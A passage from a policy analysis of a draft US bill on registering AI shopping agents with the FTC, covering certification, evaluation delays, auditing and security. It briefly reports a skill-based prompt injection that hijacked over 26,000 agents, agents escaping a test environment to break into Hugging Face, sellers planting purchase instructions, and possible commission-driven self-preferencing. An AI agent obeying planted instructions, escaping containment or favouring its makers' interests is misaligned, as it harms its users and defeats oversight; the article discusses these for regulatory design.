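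A declaration also can't establish how well an agent resists prompt injection. Developers would have to test for that, but the draft sets no pass mark. Independent certification bodies could fill the gap, because they would publish standards at least as strict as the legal duties and reassess agents periodically. The FTC would presume that a certified agent complied with its duties unless someone showed otherwise.

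The FTC couldn't recognise a certification body if a single platform or agent company owned it, controlled it or provided most of its revenue. This is better than the EU's scheme for Android, in which Google approves the certifiers. But a body could still get 45% of its income from one large company and 45% from another, and would then have good reason not to offend either. The rule should limit a body's total income from the companies it certifies or provide another source of funding.

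### Six months for a small developer

The FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate a registration. The draft requires a company to register before its agents use a platform's interface, but it doesn't clearly require the company to wait for the evaluation.

If the company had to wait six months, the three people behind Larder would cost it $144,000, at $8,000 a month each, while their agent couldn't enter any large platform through the new interface. A company such as Google could easily afford this. The draft doesn't provide for automatic approval of the registration if the evaluator misses the deadline.

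If companies don't have to wait, small developers could start at once, but so could dishonest ones. An agent that nobody had examined could have access to its users' shopping, social media and payment accounts for six months.

The FTC could avoid both problems by giving new agents limited powers. Larder might browse and fill a basket from the first day, while the customer confirmed each payment and any new address. It would get wider powers after passing the evaluation. The draft already lets the FTC set the scope of an agent's access, so this wouldn't need a new law.

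The draft registers companies rather than individual versions of their agents. Larder's makers could therefore replace its model without applying again, saving them a lot of time. As with the Android certificates, though, a short test after each major change would be sensible.

### Does the technology exist?

Goodman argues that the technology needed to govern agents this way isn't ready. The draft depends on reliable records, a way for users to withdraw consent immediately, and better security than developers can provide today. An agent's explanation of its own reasoning may be inaccurate. When several agents work together, it can be impossible to trace a bad result to the agent responsible.

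This objection is weaker for record-keeping than for loyalty. The draft requires records of an agent's actions, not its reasons, and software can already record that an agent opened a page, chose a product and paid. But such a record wouldn't show whether the agent chose the product for its user's benefit.

Suppose Larder buys a more expensive detergent from a seller that pays Larder's makers a commission. The agent may have favoured the seller because of the commission, or it may have wrongly inferred from past orders that the customer prefers that brand. Goodman points out that an honest mistake may be hard to tell from self-preferencing. The record of one purchase wouldn't show which had happened, but an auditor could run the same thousand shopping requests twice, changing only which seller paid the commission. If Larder's choices shifted towards whichever seller was paying, that would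 suggest self-preferencing.

Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is a fatal flaw, because government can push companies to develop better auditing methods. But she doubts that interoperability rules are easy to enforce, given the EU's difficulties with Apple and Meta.

### Can the FTC do the work?

The draft would give the FTC a lot of work, some of it due quickly, and no additional money. The FTC would evaluate registrations, hear appeals, review fees, investigate complaints and regularly assess both platforms and agent companies.

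| Time after the bill becomes law | What is due |
|---|---|
| 120 days | Platforms give agent developers documentation for their interfaces |
| 180 days | The FTC sets rules for verifying agents' requests and withdrawing consent |
| 180 days | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identifies or develops technical standards |
| 1 year at the latest | The FTC issues its main regulations, and the law takes effect even if they are late |

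Platforms would thus have to document their interfaces two months before NIST had to identify the standards. If the FTC missed its deadline, platforms might have to admit registered agents before anyone knew exactly what registration required.

The number of registrations could also be very large, because the draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. This would help someone like the woman with the open-source agent, who couldn't enrol with Visa because no company backed it. But before her own software could use the interface, she would have to register with the FTC, which would then know that she ran it.

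The security researchers who planted instructions through a skill in June gained control of more than 26,000 agents, so self-run agents are already common. Not all of them were in the United States, but if 26,000 people registered and each application took one hour to evaluate, the work would take more than 14 full-time employees a year. It would make more sense to exempt people who run an agent only for themselves from full evaluation and to limit what their agents can do without confirmation.

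The register could also be open to political influence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the bill's registration requirement may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is. A president could press the commissioners to register a friendly company quickly or remove one owned by a critic. The FTC doesn't sell a competing agent, but its decisions would affect access to every large platform at once. A developer could presumably challenge an unfair decision in court, but a small company might not survive until the case ended.

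### Objections from business

Technology groups opposed a related bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, when Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar revived it in 2026. They said it would hurt consumers and single out successful businesses, the Miami Herald reports. They could raise the same objections to Warner's bill, which also applies only to the largest platforms. But a size threshold makes sense, because an agent is harmed most when a very large platform refuses it access.

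Security is a better reason for concern. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far compulsory access would give attackers new ways into a platform. An agent company with a million users could be an attractive target, since anyone who hacked it might be able to act in all their accounts. But shops already struggle to recognise agents such as Comet. A separate interface would let them identify an agent, limit what it can do and cut it off quickly.

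When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack that OpenAI had reported the same day, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Registration wouldn't have stopped the agents, because they exploited security flaws instead of asking for access. Another of Warner's bills, which would require testing of advanced models before release, is more relevant to that danger.

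The bill could also reduce platforms' advertising revenue, the same loss that Amazon faces from Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to influence agents instead of people. They might legitimately write product descriptions that agents can easily read, or dishonestly plant instructions to buy the product. Regulators would have to decide which ways of influencing agents count as manipulation.

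Like the card networks' schemes, the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, such as booking a far more expensive hotel room than the customer expected. The draft would create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but the group's task doesn't mention consumers. The customer could complain to the FTC, but the draft creates no new right to sue for the cost of the room.
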